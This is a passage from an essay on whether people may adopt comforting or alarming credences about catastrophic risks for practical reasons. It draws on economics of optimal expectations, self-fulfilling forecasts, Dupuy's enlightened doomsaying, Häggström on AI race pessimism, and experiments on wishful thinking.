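In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) built a general economic theory on this kind of trade-off. They assume that people enjoy or dread the future before it arrives, so an investor who overestimates next year's returns is happier this year but does worse by acting on the overestimate. "Optimal expectations" are the beliefs that give a person the highest average well-being over their life, counting both the anticipation and the outcomes. Brunnermeier and Parker calculate this average with the true probabilities, although the person's own credences determine how the anticipation feels.

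Some optimism is usually best in this theory, for the same reason as in the precaution example. A small shift away from an accurate credence brings a gain proportional to the size of the shift, while the harm is proportional to its square. Investors in the theory overestimate the returns on what they have bought, and may buy lottery-like assets even though they should expect to lose money on them.

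In Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, people are optimistic about their own prospects, but not necessarily about the world. In one example, a risky asset has a 75% chance of a good return. The 78% of investors who put that chance at 82% buy the asset, while the other 22% put it at 38% and bet against it. Both groups are equally well off, and nobody holds the true probability. Someone whose money or reputation depended on a disaster happening could similarly benefit from overestimating its chance.

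The best credence can also be far from the evidence. Brunnermeier and Parker's formula gives anticipation as much weight as the outcome. In the precaution example with L = 100, an engineer at 10% expects to lose 7.5 units, which is the expected loss of 10 minus the net benefit of precaution. If dread is proportional to that figure, a credence of zero removes 7.5 units of dread and makes the real prospects only 2.5 units worse. By this standard, zero is better than 10% or anything in between. *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* describes a similar case, in which an optimist decides that no effort is necessary, makes none, and looks forward to a perfect result, but on average gets a worse one. *Wishful Thinking* adds a penalty for beliefs that fit the evidence badly, which could stop people from moving so far from it.

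Brunnermeier and Parker try to explain how people behave, and they call the resulting beliefs incorrect. They also assume the bias is unconscious, so people in the theory can't work backwards to the true probabilities. An engineer who used the formula deliberately would still know the 10% figure and would have to forget it.

### Workers in dangerous jobs

George Akerlof and William Dickens studied a similar problem in 1982, using the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. In their model, people have some control over their beliefs and can foresee how changing them will affect their later actions. In the Foundation for Economic Education's summary, workers take hazardous jobs for the higher wages, come to believe the jobs are safe, and then don't buy the available safety equipment. Akerlof and Dickens used this to argue for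 safety legislation.

*An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance* (Yang 2025) gives a numerical example. A worker at a chemical plant thinks that a chemical is equally likely to be safe or poisonous. A period of work there is worth 2 units if the chemical is safe and −4 if it is poisonous, for an expected value of −1. During a slump the alternative is worth −4, so the worker takes the job. When the economy recovers, the alternative rises to 0 and the worker should quit. But the worker has meanwhile become less worried about the chemical, to escape the fear of working with it. If their credence that it is poisonous has fallen below one in three, they stay. They have learned nothing new about the chemical, and by their original credence each further period is worth 1 unit less than quitting.

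Real workers seem less deluded than this. According to Econlib, an online economics library, a survey of 496 workers found that only 24% in the safest industries considered their jobs dangerous, compared with 100% in the most dangerous, such as logging. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* describes workers who take jobs without fully understanding the risks, learn about them from experience, and quit if the wage isn't worth it.

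However, loggers can know that logging is dangerous and still think they personally will be fine. Seabury and colleagues report in *Behavioral Economics and Research on Workplace Injuries* that workers become more confident that they can control a hazard the longer they go without an accident. Singleton (2024), in *Risk Perception, Dread, and the Value of Statistical Life*, found almost no correlation between actual and perceived risk of death among American workers who had not finished high school. Akerlof and Dickens's story may therefore be true of some workers and not others. This evidence does not show that a wish for comfort caused the errors, since people can also underestimate a risk because nobody has told them about it.

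### When the loss is rare, irreversible and someone else's

Workers who talk themselves out of wearing a mask get the comfort but also breathe the fumes. Brunnermeier and Parker likewise compare a person's comfort with their own losses. A safety engineer's credence, however, affects many other people. Suppose the loss of 100 units falls equally on 100 people, including the engineer, and they also share the cost of precaution. By the earlier calculation, a credence of zero would save the engineer 0.075 units of dread and add 0.025 units to their own expected loss, for a net gain of 0.05 units. The other 99 people would together lose about 2.5 units in expectation. The engineer's comfort would offset the total expected loss of 2.5 units only if their dread were at least 33 times as strong, perhaps because they dreaded other people's losses as well as their own.

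This problem also applies to someone with little influence over the decision, because so many lives are at stake that the expected loss is still substantial. Suppose a voter has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether to take the first precaution, the one with a net gain of 2 units, against a catastrophe that would kill a million people. Rejecting it would be as bad as 20,000 deaths, so voting on the wrong credence has an expected loss of 0.02 lives. That is like accepting a 1 in 50 chance that a stranger will die.

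The theories also depend on time and repetition. Brunnermeier and Parker say that optimal beliefs make a person happiest on average "across repeated realizations of uncertainty", which is reasonable for an investor with many good and bad years ahead. An event that happens at most once still has an expected loss, but an optimist can't count on many years of comfort to make up for a bad year that ends everything. People also can't learn about an existential catastrophe the way workers learn about a dangerous job, by seeing an accident and then quitting, and each quiet year may reassure them more than it should.

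Finally, Brunnermeier and Parker assume that people know the outcome of each action in each possible state of the world, and are wrong only about the probabilities. With an unprecedented technology, the engineer may also be wrong about how bad the catastrophe would be or how well the precautions would work. If L is really 200 rather than 100, a shift that seemed to lose the engineer 1.6 units loses 6.4.

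### One credence for feeling and another for acting

All these losses would disappear if the engineer could feel as if the risk were 2% and still act on 10%. Dickens (1986), in *Crime and Punishment Again*, confirms this in his own model, where people lose nothing by holding a comforting belief if they can return to the correct one when they next have to decide.

Dickens doubts that people can do this, because a belief that makes everyday life comfortable has to be very general and will probably carry over to unusual situations. In his model, people who feel uneasy about their decision not to commit crimes persuade themselves that crime isn't worthwhile, and still believe it when an easy opportunity comes along. In his worked example, the share who take the opportunity drops from 48% to 4% when the penalty reaches the level at which people start persuading themselves. The mistaken belief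 benefits everyone else in this case, but on a safety team it would put others at risk, because an engineer who felt comfortable on ordinary evenings would also be slower to react to an odd reading on an unusual one.

Brunnermeier and Parker simply rule the possibility out. In their theory, you can't enjoy the thought that you will be rich tomorrow while saving as if you won't be. This may be too strict, since people do seem to enjoy daydreams that they wouldn't bet on. But a daydream is not a credence, and an engineer who acted on 10% in every decision would still have a credence of 10% on most accounts, whatever they imagined at bedtime. (Acceptance may offer some of the same benefits without a changed credence.)

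A team could write down the 10% figure and use it in every formal calculation to keep the engineer's private optimism out. This would protect the large decisions, but not the many small ones that nobody calculates, such as which anomaly to investigate first or how hard to argue with a manager.

### Choosing the belief after the decisions

The engineer might instead make every decision at 10% and only then move to 2%. In Yang's example, the worker's new belief does harm only because the worker has a second decision to make. If the worker had already handed in their notice, they could have spent their last weeks at the plant believing the chemical was safe. A passenger on a plane that has taken off is in a similar position. When no one's actions will depend on a credence, the decision cost is zero, and a pragmatist needs only a small benefit to justify the shift.

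It is hard to be sure that no decisions remain. Suppose the engineer uses the evidence-based 10% to choose and install the best level of protection, which removes half the risk, and then shifts to 2%. A test later fails in a way that is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Starting from 10%, the engineer would raise the credence to about 36% and should then remove the whole risk, for a further net gain of about 10 units. Starting from 2%, the engineer raises it to only about 9%, where the existing protection already looks slightly excessive, and so does nothing. The original decision was sound, but the later shift forgoes that gain, a loss more than six times as large as the loss from using 2% from the start with no further test.

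The engineer could guard against this by deciding in advance what to do if a test fails and giving a colleague the authority to do it. Yang notes that the chemical worker would also like to commit to quitting before fear changes what they believe. But commitments cover only events someone foresaw, and with a new technology the important warning may be one nobody expected. Even a retired engineer may still vote, or get a call from a former colleague asking whether a strange result is worth worrying about.

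### Exaggerating a risk to secure caution

An engineer who fears that the company will be careless might instead talk themselves up from 10% to 18%, hoping to push harder for precautions as a result. In the example above, this does exactly as much harm as talking themselves down to 2%. The engineer removes 90% of the risk instead of 50%, and the extra protection costs 1.6 units more than it is worth.

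The two errors are not equally bad, since a company can recover from wasted money but not from an existential catastrophe. That is a good reason to put a higher value on L, but raising the credence as well would count the loss twice. If the engineer has already counted the loss in full and still wants to be careful, perhaps because the estimates are so uncertain, they can add a safety margin without changing their credence, just as a bridge builder can design for twice the expected load without believing that heavier lorries are coming.

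In the first example, the company could adopt the rule that a precaution is worth taking if its expected benefit is at least half its cost. The break-even credence for the precaution that costs 3 units would then fall from 6% to 3%. An engineer with a credence of 10% would accept any similar precaution that cost up to 10 units, as would an engineer without the rule whose credence was inflated to 20%. But with the rule, everyone could see the margin, and the company could change it without disputing anyone's estimate of the risk.

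A safety margin and an inflated credence have different effects when the remedy is dangerous. Suppose a drastic countermeasure would remove the original risk but has a 15% chance of causing an equally large disaster. If the engineer's credence in the original disaster is 10%, the engineer should reject the countermeasure, because it would raise the expected loss from 10 units to 15. An engineer who had inflated that credence to 20% out of caution would think the countermeasure lowered the expected loss from 20 units to 15, and so would have a reason to take the greater risk.

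## Forecasts that change the chance of what they predict

An engineer who lowers a credence in order to sleep makes worse decisions because the danger stays the same. But some beliefs change the chance that they are true, and James's most persuasive case for faith involves one of them. *Self-Verifying Beliefs* reprints the passage, in which a climber in the Alps can escape a bad position only by a terrible leap. The climber has never tried anything like it, and so has no evidence of being able to do it. Confidence would steady the climber's feet. A climber who has just read Clifford, and thinks it sinful to act on an untested assumption, will hesitate until exhausted and then jump badly. In another version of the story, in Quote Garden's *Quotations from “Is Life Worth Living?” by William James*, James adds that faith in a result is often "the only thing that makes the result come true".

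Suppose confident climbers make the leap 90% of the time and frightened ones 30% of the time. A climber who knows this has a strong practical reason to become confident, and once confident, can have a 90% credence in success that fits the evidence. But the evidence doesn't support the certainty that James describes, because one confident climber in ten still falls. If only complete certainty improves the odds, the climber has to choose between an accurate credence and a useful one, just as the engineer does.

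### Self-consistent credences

Reaber's *Rational Feedback* treats such cases in general. Suppose a mind reader measures your credence c in a claim and then sets the claim's chance to f(c), where f is a rule you know. If f(c) differs from c, you hold a credence that you know differs from the chance. Reaber argues that this is irrational, so a rational credence must be self-consistent, meaning that it equals the chance that results from holding it (c = f(c)). In mathematical terms, such a credence is a fixed point of f.

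People's credences about a catastrophe can change its chance without a mind reader, because they affect what people do about the danger. Let c be the credence in catastrophe that people share, and f(c) the chance of catastrophe when they share it. The table gives three possible rules for f.

| Case | Chance of catastrophe | Self-consistent credences |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Despair | 80% if the shared credence is 50% or more, otherwise 10% | 10% and 80% |
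| (b) Alarm | 5% if the shared credence is 30% or more, otherwise 60% | None |
| (c) No influence | 10% whatever the credence | 10% |

Case (c) is the engineer's original problem, and it describes most people who worry about global catastrophes. Even if a whole population's credence affects the risk, one person's usually has almost no effect. Suppose a million people affect the risk equally, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 10% to 2% if they all lowered their credence from 10% to 2%. If only one of them does so, the chance falls by eight millionths of a percentage point, and the evidence supports a credence of 9.999992%. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, that reduction would save 0.08 lives in expectation, which is some reason to want it. But the person would still be wrong about the risk by almost eight percentage points, and would make worse decisions as a result.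 James's argument doesn't apply here, because holding the lower credence does almost nothing to make it accurate.

### When hope and despair are both accurate

In case (a), people who think the chance of catastrophe is 50% or more give up, and the catastrophe becomes likely because nobody is working to prevent it. A shared credence of 10% would be right because people would keep working, and a shared credence of 80% would also be right because they would stop. People may learn from test results and the record of similar technologies how the chance depends on their credence, but they can't learn from them which of the two credences to adopt.

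Evidence about people, including their past behaviour, can sometimes settle which credence to hold. Someone who knows that everyone else has already given up should have a credence of 80%, since their hope won't get the others to try again. Reaber points out that someone who has faced many such cases and always ended up at the same kind of fixed point would be irrational to expect a different kind next time. The choice is therefore open only to a group that hasn't yet decided, or to someone who can influence it.

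That group has overwhelming practical reasons to hold the lower credence. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss is 800 units at the higher credence and 100 at the lower one. Economists noticed the same structure in election forecasts in the 1950s. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a public prediction can be correct if people react to it, a question Reaber discusses. A high estimate of a candidate's vote might attract more voters, so several estimates could each be right once published. Reaber suggests that an honest forecaster who likes the candidate should publish the highest of them.

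This is a much better argument for choosing a credence for practical reasons than the one about the engineer's sleep, but it justifies very little. The group can use it to choose 10% over 80%, but no one can use it to choose 2%, because the chance is still 10% when people believe it is 2%.

### Velleman's epistemic freedom

The philosopher David Velleman has defended this kind of choice most fully. As Holton explains in *Free Will XV*, Velleman thinks that an intention is a self-fulfilling belief about what you will do. The future can therefore be "epistemically open", meaning that several incompatible descriptions of it are available and whichever one you affirm will be correct. *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs and Doxastic Voluntarism in contemporary epistemology* illustrates this with someone who will become a millionaire if, and only because, they believe they will. Velleman thinks this person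 has a licence to believe it, and that wanting the money can legitimately settle the matter. (Peels's mind-reader who pays $10 for a belief is a cheaper version of the same case.)

Antill (2018), in *Epistemic freedom revisited*, objects that Velleman confuses acquiring a true belief with believing what is true. As in Peels's case, you can show in advance that either belief would be true if you held it, but you can't show whether you will become a millionaire, and a practical reason can't settle that. Likewise, the group in case (a) know that 10% would be accurate if they adopted it, but they don't yet know that the chance is 10%.

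Reaber thinks Velleman is closer to the truth than most philosophers allow. When a credence sets the chance of what it predicts, one formed without prior evidence would be just as accurate, so it is hard to see what critics protect by insisting that people form beliefs only in response to evidence. In one example, the king of Mars makes a captive his adviser. Each morning the captive studies a prisoner's file, and the king then sets the prisoner's chance of dying equal to the captive's credence that he will die. At first the captive probably couldn't make those credences match their own wishes, but after many days they might come to see themselves as simply deciding whether each prisoner lives. Reaber leaves open whether the captive would also be choosing what to believe.

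The comparison with decisions suggests a way for evidentialists to accept 10% in case (a). Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, notes that you can conclude that you will lose either by predicting it or by deciding to, and thinks the two differ in the reasons you use. A prediction rests on ordinary evidence that you are likely to lose. If the group in case (a) decides to continue working because the work is worthwhile, its members can then predict that they will, and the evidence supports 10%. Their practical reasons were reasons to do the work, and the credence came afterwards. Fernandes, in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, similarly distinguishes the claim that evidence leaves a person's decision open from the stronger claim that people may form beliefs unconstrained by evidence. Case (a) seems to need only the weaker claim, provided the group can decide to work before settling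 on a credence.

That proviso fails if people can't make themselves work until they feel hopeful. They would then need the credence first, as James's climber does, and the disagreement between Velleman and Antill would matter in practice.

### Pursuing accuracy by changing the facts

Someone who cares only about accuracy also has a reason to prefer 10% in case (a). The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 at 10% and 0.16 at 80%, and the expected logarithmic penalties are 0.325 and 0.500 nats. Both penalties are lower at 10% because an event with a 10% chance is easier to predict than one with an 80% chance. Reaber shows that, in general, expected accuracy is highest at whichever self-consistent credence is furthest from 50%.

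Accuracy and survival agree here only because of the particular numbers chosen. If despair raised the chance of catastrophe to 95% instead of 80%, its expected Brier penalty would be only 0.0475. Despair would then be the more accurate attitude, because it would make the catastrophe almost certain and therefore easier to forecast.

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves examined several cases in which people could become more accurate by changing the facts. In one, a man is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Any credence from 0 to 1 therefore matches the chance it produces. The expected Brier penalty for a credence of x is x(1 − x), which is zero when x is 0 or 1. If the man cared only about accuracy, he would have no reason to prefer being certain of landing to being certain of falling.

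In Greaves's strangest case, Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. If she is certain that the first child is not there, all ten will come out. If Emily believes what she sees, her expected Brier penalty is 0 for the first child and 0.25 for each of the others, or 2.5 in total. If she denied it, her penalty would be 1 for the first child and 0 for the rest. Her credences would be more accurate overall, but it seems absurd that she should deny that a child is in front of her.

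Choosing 10% in case (a) doesn't require the group to believe anything against its evidence, so it differs from taking this bribe. But Greaves's cases make it hard to defend the choice on accuracy alone. Someone who thinks 10% is the right choice even when despair would be more predictable must be relying on how terrible a catastrophe would be.

### When every forecast defeats itself

Case (b) has the opposite structure. If people have a credence of 60%, they take drastic measures and the chance falls to 5%. If they have a credence of 5%, they relax and the chance rises to 60%. Whatever credence they have, they can work out that it is wrong.

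The credence that comes closest to the chance it produces is 30%, which is just enough to cause alarm and is 25 points above the resulting chance of 5%. It also has the lowest expected Brier penalty, 0.11. Reaber rejects choosing a credence this way, because someone who knows that the chance is 5% shouldn't have a credence of 30%, even if every other credence would leave a larger gap. An imprecise credence doesn't obviously help either, since it is meant for cases where you don't know the chance, and here you do.

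Real people are unlikely to face exactly this problem, because it depends on a sudden jump at 30%. Reaber credits Herbert Simon with observing, also in 1954, that if f has no jumps, there must be at least one self-consistent forecast. Suppose the chance falls steadily from 60% to 5% as the shared credence rises from 20% to 40%. At a credence of about 31%, people take just enough precautions to make the chance about 31%.

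However, an accurate forecast may be a bad one to publish. If an honest forecaster announces 31% and everyone believes it, the chance of catastrophe will be 31%. If the forecaster exaggerated and announced 40%, the chance would fall to 5%. With a loss of 1,000 units, the exaggeration would prevent an expected loss of about 260 units. This is a much stronger case for a false credence than the engineer had.

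The forecaster can avoid the choice by publishing two conditional figures, 60% if people do little and 5% if they take every available measure. The French traffic service Bison Futé does something similar. According to Dupuy's *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, it announces how bad the roads would be if drivers didn't change their plans, not how bad they will be. When many drivers then leave earlier or take another route, nobody thinks the service made a mistake.

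Conditional forecasts remove the paradox if people base their decisions on the difference between the two figures. For a loss of 1,000 units, full precautions reduce the expected loss by 550 units. If the precautions cost less than that, people should take them even if they are confident that everyone will. They can then hold the correct credence of 5% without relaxing. But people sometimes relax, as when parents stop vaccinating their children against a disease that vaccination has made rare. Case (b) is more serious the more often people treat a low risk as a reason to drop the precautions that made it low.

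### Jonas and the prophecy of doom

The German philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that when a technology might endanger humanity, people should give more weight to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss. They may miss some benefits by being too cautious, but they could lose everything if the prophecy of bliss is wrong.

If Jonas's rule means that people should raise their credence in catastrophe, it counts the size of the loss twice. It is easier to defend as a safety margin or as a guide to which warnings to investigate first. Jonas also had a point about feedback. In a passage Dupuy quotes in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Jonas says that people make prophecies of doom to prevent what they predict, so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists when things turn out well.

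Scoring rules produce this injustice. In case (b), a forecaster who announces 60% and is believed reduces the chance to 5%, and then has an expected Brier penalty of 0.35. A colleague who waits until the chance has fallen and then announces 5% has an expected penalty of 0.0475. The first forecaster's penalty is about seven times larger, even though the warning may have saved everyone. A fair judge would score the warning as a forecast of what would have happened without it, but nobody can observe that.

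### Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy develops Jonas's idea into what he calls enlightened doomsaying. *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* argues that people often fail to believe what they know, so a lack of knowledge isn't the main obstacle to preventing catastrophes. Henri Bergson, for example, recalled that before 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. Dupuy thinks a catastrophe will motivate people only if they see it as a real part of their future.

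He illustrates this with a parable by Günther Anders. Noah, tired of giving warnings that nobody heeds, dresses in mourning and tells a crowd he is grieving for them because they will die in tomorrow's flood. That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false". Noah treats the flood as fated, and the carpenter responds by trying to avert it.

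Dupuy explains how this could make sense by contrasting two views of time. In "occurring time", the future branches, and preventing a catastrophe means taking a branch on which it doesn't happen. In "projected time", there is one future, which is already fixed, although people's present actions cause it. Predicting the future in projected time means looking for a fixed point, a future that people will bring about by reacting to their expectation of it. Dupuy's model is the French system of economic planning, which aimed to find a picture of the future attractive enough for people to want it and credible enough for them to bring it about. Choosing such a picture is like choosing 10% in case (a).

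Predictions of doom are harder to fit into this picture because they provoke people to prevent what they predict. Dupuy accepts that the catastrophe can't be the fixed point. He proposes predicting a future in which people avert the catastrophe, "barring an accident". The accident's very small probability, ε, keeps the catastrophe in the predicted future so that people continue to fear it.

In case (b), a forecast like this fails. People avert the catastrophe, barring an accident, in the future where its chance is 5%. But people with a credence of 5% relax, and the chance goes back up to 60%. A 5% forecast would be self-consistent only if the threshold for alarm were 5% or below, instead of 30%, because people would then keep taking precautions against the remaining risk. Dupuy's solution therefore depends on people continuing to fear a catastrophe they expect to avoid, and projected time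 doesn't establish that psychological claim.

Dupuy could reply that this misreads ε as an ordinary probability. His 2020 article denies that the uncertainty of such a future can be given a probability, because the predicted future contains both the catastrophe and its absence, somewhat like superposed states in quantum mechanics. But his earlier essay put the probability of failure at ε and of success at 1 − ε. And if no probability applies, it is unclear what credence an enlightened doomsayer should have, or how to decide which precautions are worth taking.

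Other critics worry that people who think a catastrophe is fated will do nothing. Benoît Pelopidas has suggested that people who see how hard Dupuy's method is to practise may just hope for good luck. Dupuy shares the worry about fatalism and criticises the French "collapsologists", who predict the collapse of industrial civilisation. One of them, Yves Cochet, has called collapse certain by about 2030 and thinks people can alter the path to it only marginally. Dupuy argues that such predictions discourage action and so make catastrophe more likely, and that blithe confidence that humanity always muddles through has the same effect. He quotes Karl Jaspers, who wrote that people who are certain of war help to bring it about, as do people who are certain of peace, because they grow careless.

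Dupuy calls it absurd to think that being certain of a catastrophe gives us the best chance of avoiding it, though some collapsologists attribute that view to him. On his account, an event can be inevitable once it has happened and still have been improbable, so seeing a catastrophe as part of a fixed future doesn't require a credence near 100%. His enlightened doomsaying is therefore better understood as advice about how to picture a catastrophe than as advice to raise one's credence in it.

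Dupuy's best evidence comes from nuclear near misses. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, concluded that the world had survived the Cold War by luck. Dupuy suggests that the repeated near misses may also have kept people from becoming complacent. Both could be true, but we would hear this argument only in a world where none of the near misses had led to nuclear war.

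In *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, a review of Dupuy's book, Childs (2025) finds little to criticise but wishes Dupuy had said more about how natural catastrophes differ from human-caused ones. The difference matters because a prophecy can change whether leaders start a war, but it can affect an asteroid strike only if someone has the means to deflect the asteroid.

### Pessimism about slowing AI

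The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström applies a similar idea to AI in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough* (2024). He distinguishes pessimism about whether researchers can solve the technical problem of aligning advanced AI from pessimism about whether companies and countries can agree not to build an AI that might wipe out humanity.

Pessimism about the technical problem could demoralise people, but he expects researchers to go on studying such an interesting question whatever its prospects. He thinks undue pessimism about an agreement is much more dangerous, because a company that expects its rivals to race has less reason to hold back. The ability to coordinate consists largely of trust that coordination will work. He therefore objects to the advice of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who was hopeful about alignment but recommended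 that the United States race ahead, because he thought China would never hold back unless a clearly superior United States forced it to.

Whether Häggström is right about the self-fulfilling effect depends on what the racers want. Suppose two laboratories each gain 10 units if both hold back, and nothing if both race. A laboratory that holds back alone loses 10, and one that races alone gains 5. If a laboratory's credence that its rival will hold back is q, holding back has an expected value of 10q − 10(1 − q), or 20q − 10, and racing has an expected value of 5q. Holding back is better if q is above two thirds. If both laboratories start with a credence of 90%, both hold back. If a pessimistic report lowers both credences to 50%, both race and the report's forecast comes true.

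Now suppose that racing alone is worth 15 units. Racing is then better at every value of q, and pessimism about an agreement is accurate. More trust would only make it easier for one laboratory to exploit the other. The laboratories would instead need inspections or penalties that make cheating less profitable. Häggström's argument is strong if leaders would rather stop together than win, but much weaker otherwise.

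A single p(doom) figure can hide these differences. Someone with a high figure may think that alignment, an agreement, or both are nearly impossible. As Häggström notes, despair about alignment is a reason to try harder for an agreement. A laboratory that expects even the winner's AI to kill everyone also has less to gain from winning. Raising p(doom) could therefore make a race more or less likely, depending on which belief caused the increase.

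### How strong the effect is, and whose credence matters

Case (a) requires pessimism to have a very strong self-fulfilling effect. Between the two self-consistent values, the shared credence rises by 70 percentage points, and the chance of catastrophe must rise by the same amount. On average, each one-point increase in the credence must therefore raise the chance by a full point.

Suppose that safety researchers work 5% less if they hear that the chance of catastrophe is 50% instead of 10%, and that this raises the chance by half a percentage point. The chance then rises by an eightieth of a point for each point of credence, and only one credence, 10%, is self-consistent. If everyone moved from 10% to 2%, the chance would fall to 9.9%. If everyone moved from 10% to 50%, the added risk would be a real harm, but the chance would still be just 10.5%, far below the forecast.

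To find out whether the effect is stronger than this, researchers would need to measure both how credences affect behaviour and how that behaviour affects the risk. They could measure the effect on behaviour by showing randomly chosen groups of engineers or officials different credible forecasts and recording what they did next. Comparing pessimists with optimists would be misleading, since people who have given up may be pessimistic because they saw alarming test results. The effect on the risk is harder to measure because researchers cannot rerun an existential catastrophe with more safety research. Evidence from smaller disasters, or from arms-control talks that succeeded or failed, would help only if the same mechanisms were involved.

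A few people's credences probably do affect what happens. In the race example, the heads of two laboratories could settle the outcome between them, and a head of government deciding whether to propose a treaty might be in a similar position. Something like case (a) could arise for these people. A well-known forecaster may also influence many people, but mostly through the figure they announce. If that figure could demoralise its audience, the forecaster has a reason to think carefully about how to present it, but not to believe something else in private.

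Häggström once thought that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky should have shown more humility in public about his very bleak forecasts, to avoid discouraging others in the field. He changed his mind after seeing a chart by Chris Olah, a safety researcher at Anthropic, which showed how uncertain people were about whether alignment is trivial, impossible or somewhere in between. Häggström concluded that an expert who thinks the problem is very hard should say so. If Yudkowsky had pretended to share a more hopeful consensus, a developer might have released a system that looked safe in the laboratory but was dangerous outside it. Häggström still finds Yudkowsky overconfident, but thinks he was right to report his own judgment.

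People who want a lower credence also have a motive to exaggerate how much their credence affects the risk. They can check by asking who would act differently if they changed their mind, and how much that would change the risk. A head of government might be able to name a rival who would resume negotiations, but an engineer lying awake at home usually can't name anyone.

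## Motivated optimism: how it arises and whether it helps

The engineer wants a credence of 2% and knows it. Most people with a comfortable estimate of a danger have no such plan and think they have followed the evidence. Some are right, but others show motivated optimism, meaning that their credence in a good outcome is higher than the evidence supports because they want the outcome or want to believe in it. Psychologists use "motivated reasoning" for the general habit of reasoning towards a conclusion one wants, and "desirability bias" for cases where wanting an outcome makes people expect it more strongly.

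### A test for motive

A low estimate of risk doesn't show that someone was motivated to reach it. An engineer might say 2% because they know about a convincing repair that their colleagues haven't heard of, or because they copied a failure rate wrongly and would have made the same mistake if the result had been alarming. A cheerful engineer may still put the risk at 10%.

Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out that people may underestimate their risk of a disease because nobody has told them what causes it. People can also seem biased when they are not. De Meza and Dawson (2020), in *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be*, give the example of a man who puts his risk of bowel cancer at 2%. He looks like an optimist if the average man's risk is much higher, but his own risk may be low.

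Showing that people expect what they want doesn't prove that the desire caused the expectation. In the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Wishful thinking could explain this, but some voters may have come to support the candidate they already expected to win.

A better test is to change how desirable an outcome is, keep the evidence the same, and see whether the credence changes. A company could randomly assign engineers to two groups, give both the same test logs, and promise one group a bonus if the system proves safe and the other a bonus if it proves faulty. If the groups were large, and the first group's average credence in a fault was 4% and the second's was 9%, the bonuses would probably explain the difference.

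Extinction needs a slightly different test. Nearly everyone wants to avoid it, so that wish can't easily explain why one person puts the probability at 2% and another at 50%. People differ much more in what they would like to *believe*, since a belief may suit their job, their friends or their picture of themselves. Someone who says 2% could ask whether they would still say it if everyone they admired said 30% on no better evidence.

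### Cards and football

Krizan and Windschitl looked for studies that had varied the desirability of an outcome the participants couldn't control, and found only 17 reports. In the earliest, from 1951, children predicted whether they would draw a picture card from a pack. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. The bias was weaker in adults. Across 12 samples playing games of chance, the odds that they predicted an outcome were about 2.3 times as high when it was desirable.

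But the effect disappeared when experimenters asked people how likely an outcome was or how confident they were. The average difference across nine samples was a hundredth of a standard deviation, and about half of the results leaned towards pessimism. Five samples from more natural settings showed a small effect of a fifth of a standard deviation.

This is a problem for the view that every low p(doom) reflects wishful thinking, because p(doom) is a credence and not a yes-or-no prediction. Someone who thinks a card is equally likely to be marked or unmarked can guess the answer they would prefer without being any more confident in it. Krizan and Windschitl also suggest that people restrain their optimism when they know they will find out whether they were right.

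Small laboratory prizes may matter too little to bias people's judgment, so *Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor 2011) studied 386 fans of American football through the 17 weeks of the 2008 season. Each week the fans predicted the winner and the winning margin of every game. They could earn up to $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in their margins. Their favourite teams won half of their games, but the fans predicted a win 69% of the time. They were as biased after four months as after four weeks, even though they had become better at telling which games their team would win. The bias was stronger in weeks when they especially wanted a win and largest in evenly matched games, where they predicted a win about 70% of the time.

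That 70% is a share of predictions, not a credence, so it doesn't show how far any fan's confidence shifted. If every fan's credence had moved from 50% to 51%, every fan would have predicted a win. However, the fans also predicted margins that were too favourable, which is harder to explain by a tiny shift.

Some fans may have predicted a win out of loyalty without believing it. Simmons and Massey, in *Is optimism real?* (2012), tested this by offering fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of a single game. Even with $50 at stake, fans were much more likely than neutral people to pick the fans' team. *Not by desire alone* cites this result and an experiment that randomly assigned people a preferred outcome as easing the doubts Krizan and Windschitl had raised.

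### Electric shocks and lost money

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues came closer to the engineer's situation by giving people something to dread. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for 0.15 seconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. They knew in advance which tilt carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within eight seconds. Their answers did not affect the shocks, and they could earn money for accuracy.

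People correctly identified 72.3% of the harmless patterns but only 68.6% of the dangerous ones. The experimenters kept switching which tilt was dangerous, so a habit of answering "left" can't explain the gap. They also asked people how confident they were. Half of the patterns were dangerous, but people's average credence that they had seen a dangerous one was 48.57%. So fear changed credences here, but by less than 1.5 percentage points.

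Later experiments replaced the shocks with money. The table shows how much more accurate people were when the correct answer was good news for them than when it was bad.

| What was at stake | Task | People | Accuracy gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | Tilt of one pattern | 60 | 4 |
| Losing money | Tilt of one pattern | 221 | 17 |
| Losing money | Overall tilt of eight patterns | 426 | 4 |
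| Losing money | Majority colour among 100 dots | 407 | 8 |
| Losing money (fifth experiment) | Tilt of one pattern | 300 | 14 |
| Gaining money (fifth experiment) | Tilt of one pattern | 300 | −5 |

In the fifth experiment, both groups faced the same possible earnings. One group started with £16 and lost 50p for each bad pattern, while the other started with nothing and gained 50p for each good one. Only the group facing losses showed wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues think this may explain why earlier laboratory studies, which mostly offered prizes, found so little of it. This finding also makes their results more relevant to catastrophes, which people think of as losses.

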